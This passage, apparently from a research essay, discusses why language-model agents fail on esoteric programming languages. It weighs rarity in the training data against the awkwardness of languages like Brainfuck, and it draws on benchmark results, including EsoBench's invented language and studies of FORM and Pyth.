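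The result with the helper library is the most informative one for the second view. The library supplied pieces but no finished programs, and two of the three weaker agents then solved many more problems. This fits the idea that a model fails when it lacks the right pieces. However, the pieces came from the prompt and the agents' own work, whereas the theorems about composition concern what training covers. Haiku's failure also shows that a model can have the pieces and still be unable to combine them.

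Supporters of the third view can point out that the same problem takes more work in some languages than in others. Adding two numbers takes one line of Python, but Opus's correct Brainfuck program had 24,500 characters. Even with a 99.99% chance of getting each character right, a model writing that program directly would finish without a mistake only about 9% of the time. A shorter program might exist, but it would still be long compared with the Python version. Metaprogramming reduces the number of steps the model itself must get right, so it should help most where programs are long and easy to break.

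The Rasch model, the simplest item response model, doesn't fit the agents' scores, though. Under this model, equal scores on the same tasks imply equal ability. Opus and Sonnet each solved 64 Befunge-98 problems, so they should also do about equally well on Brainfuck, but Opus solved 64 Brainfuck problems and Sonnet solved 12. With the helper library, Sonnet also solved 64. The difficulty of a Brainfuck task therefore depends on whether the agent has built the right tools, and a single difficulty number for each task can't represent that.

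### Newer models and invented languages

*LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested newer models on FORM, a rare language for symbolic algebra, and also found that success varied widely between tasks in the same language. Without documentation, GLM-5.2 wrote no valid programs for one set of 100 tasks but completed 40.6% of a different set of 32 tasks, and GLM-5.3 completed 46.9% of the second set. The paper attributes the difference to the tasks, because those in the 32-task set are self-contained and resemble ordinary symbolic programming, while the 100 tasks depend on idioms specific to FORM. Such idioms, like the names of obscure cloud functions, are hard for a model to work out for itself.

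Worked examples also seem to help more when the language resembles a familiar one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) tested models on four other rare languages, including Pyth, which is based on Python. According to Sharma and Chopra, examples in the prompt raised accuracy on Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%. They suggest that their own examples helped so little because their five languages have no such connection to Python.

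*Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) presents an agent built specifically for unfamiliar languages. The agent searches a language's documentation by meaning instead of exact words, since a newcomer doesn't know the right terms. It then runs code to check its understanding and revises its solution.

All of these languages are public, so some examples were probably in the training data. A private, invented language avoids this problem. CaseysEvals' *EsoBench* (2025) uses one with 22 characters. A model receives a list of the language's symbols, one example program with its output, and a problem to solve. It must learn the rules without documentation by running programs, and it has at most 50 messages. A solution in the first message scores 100 points, and each further message lowers the score by two.

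The benchmark has six tasks with five versions each, and the first task requires no knowledge of the language. Nine of the first 16 models solved five of the 30 problems (16.67%), the score a model would get by solving only the first task. These models were from 2025 or earlier and had no shell in which to build tools. None of them had trained on the language, so the training density was zero for every task. The same was true of the invented puzzle language in DELTA, where success also varied widely.

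Neither benchmark separates rarity from awkwardness, because an invented language can also be awkward. A better test would use two invented languages, one as convenient as Python and the other as laborious as Brainfuck. Researchers could train some copies of a model on many programs in each language and other copies on none, then test every copy with and without a shell. If rarity is the main obstacle, training should remove most of the failures in both languages. If awkwardness is the main obstacle, untrained copies should do well in the convenient language, and trained copies should still struggle to write long programs in the laborious one without a generator.
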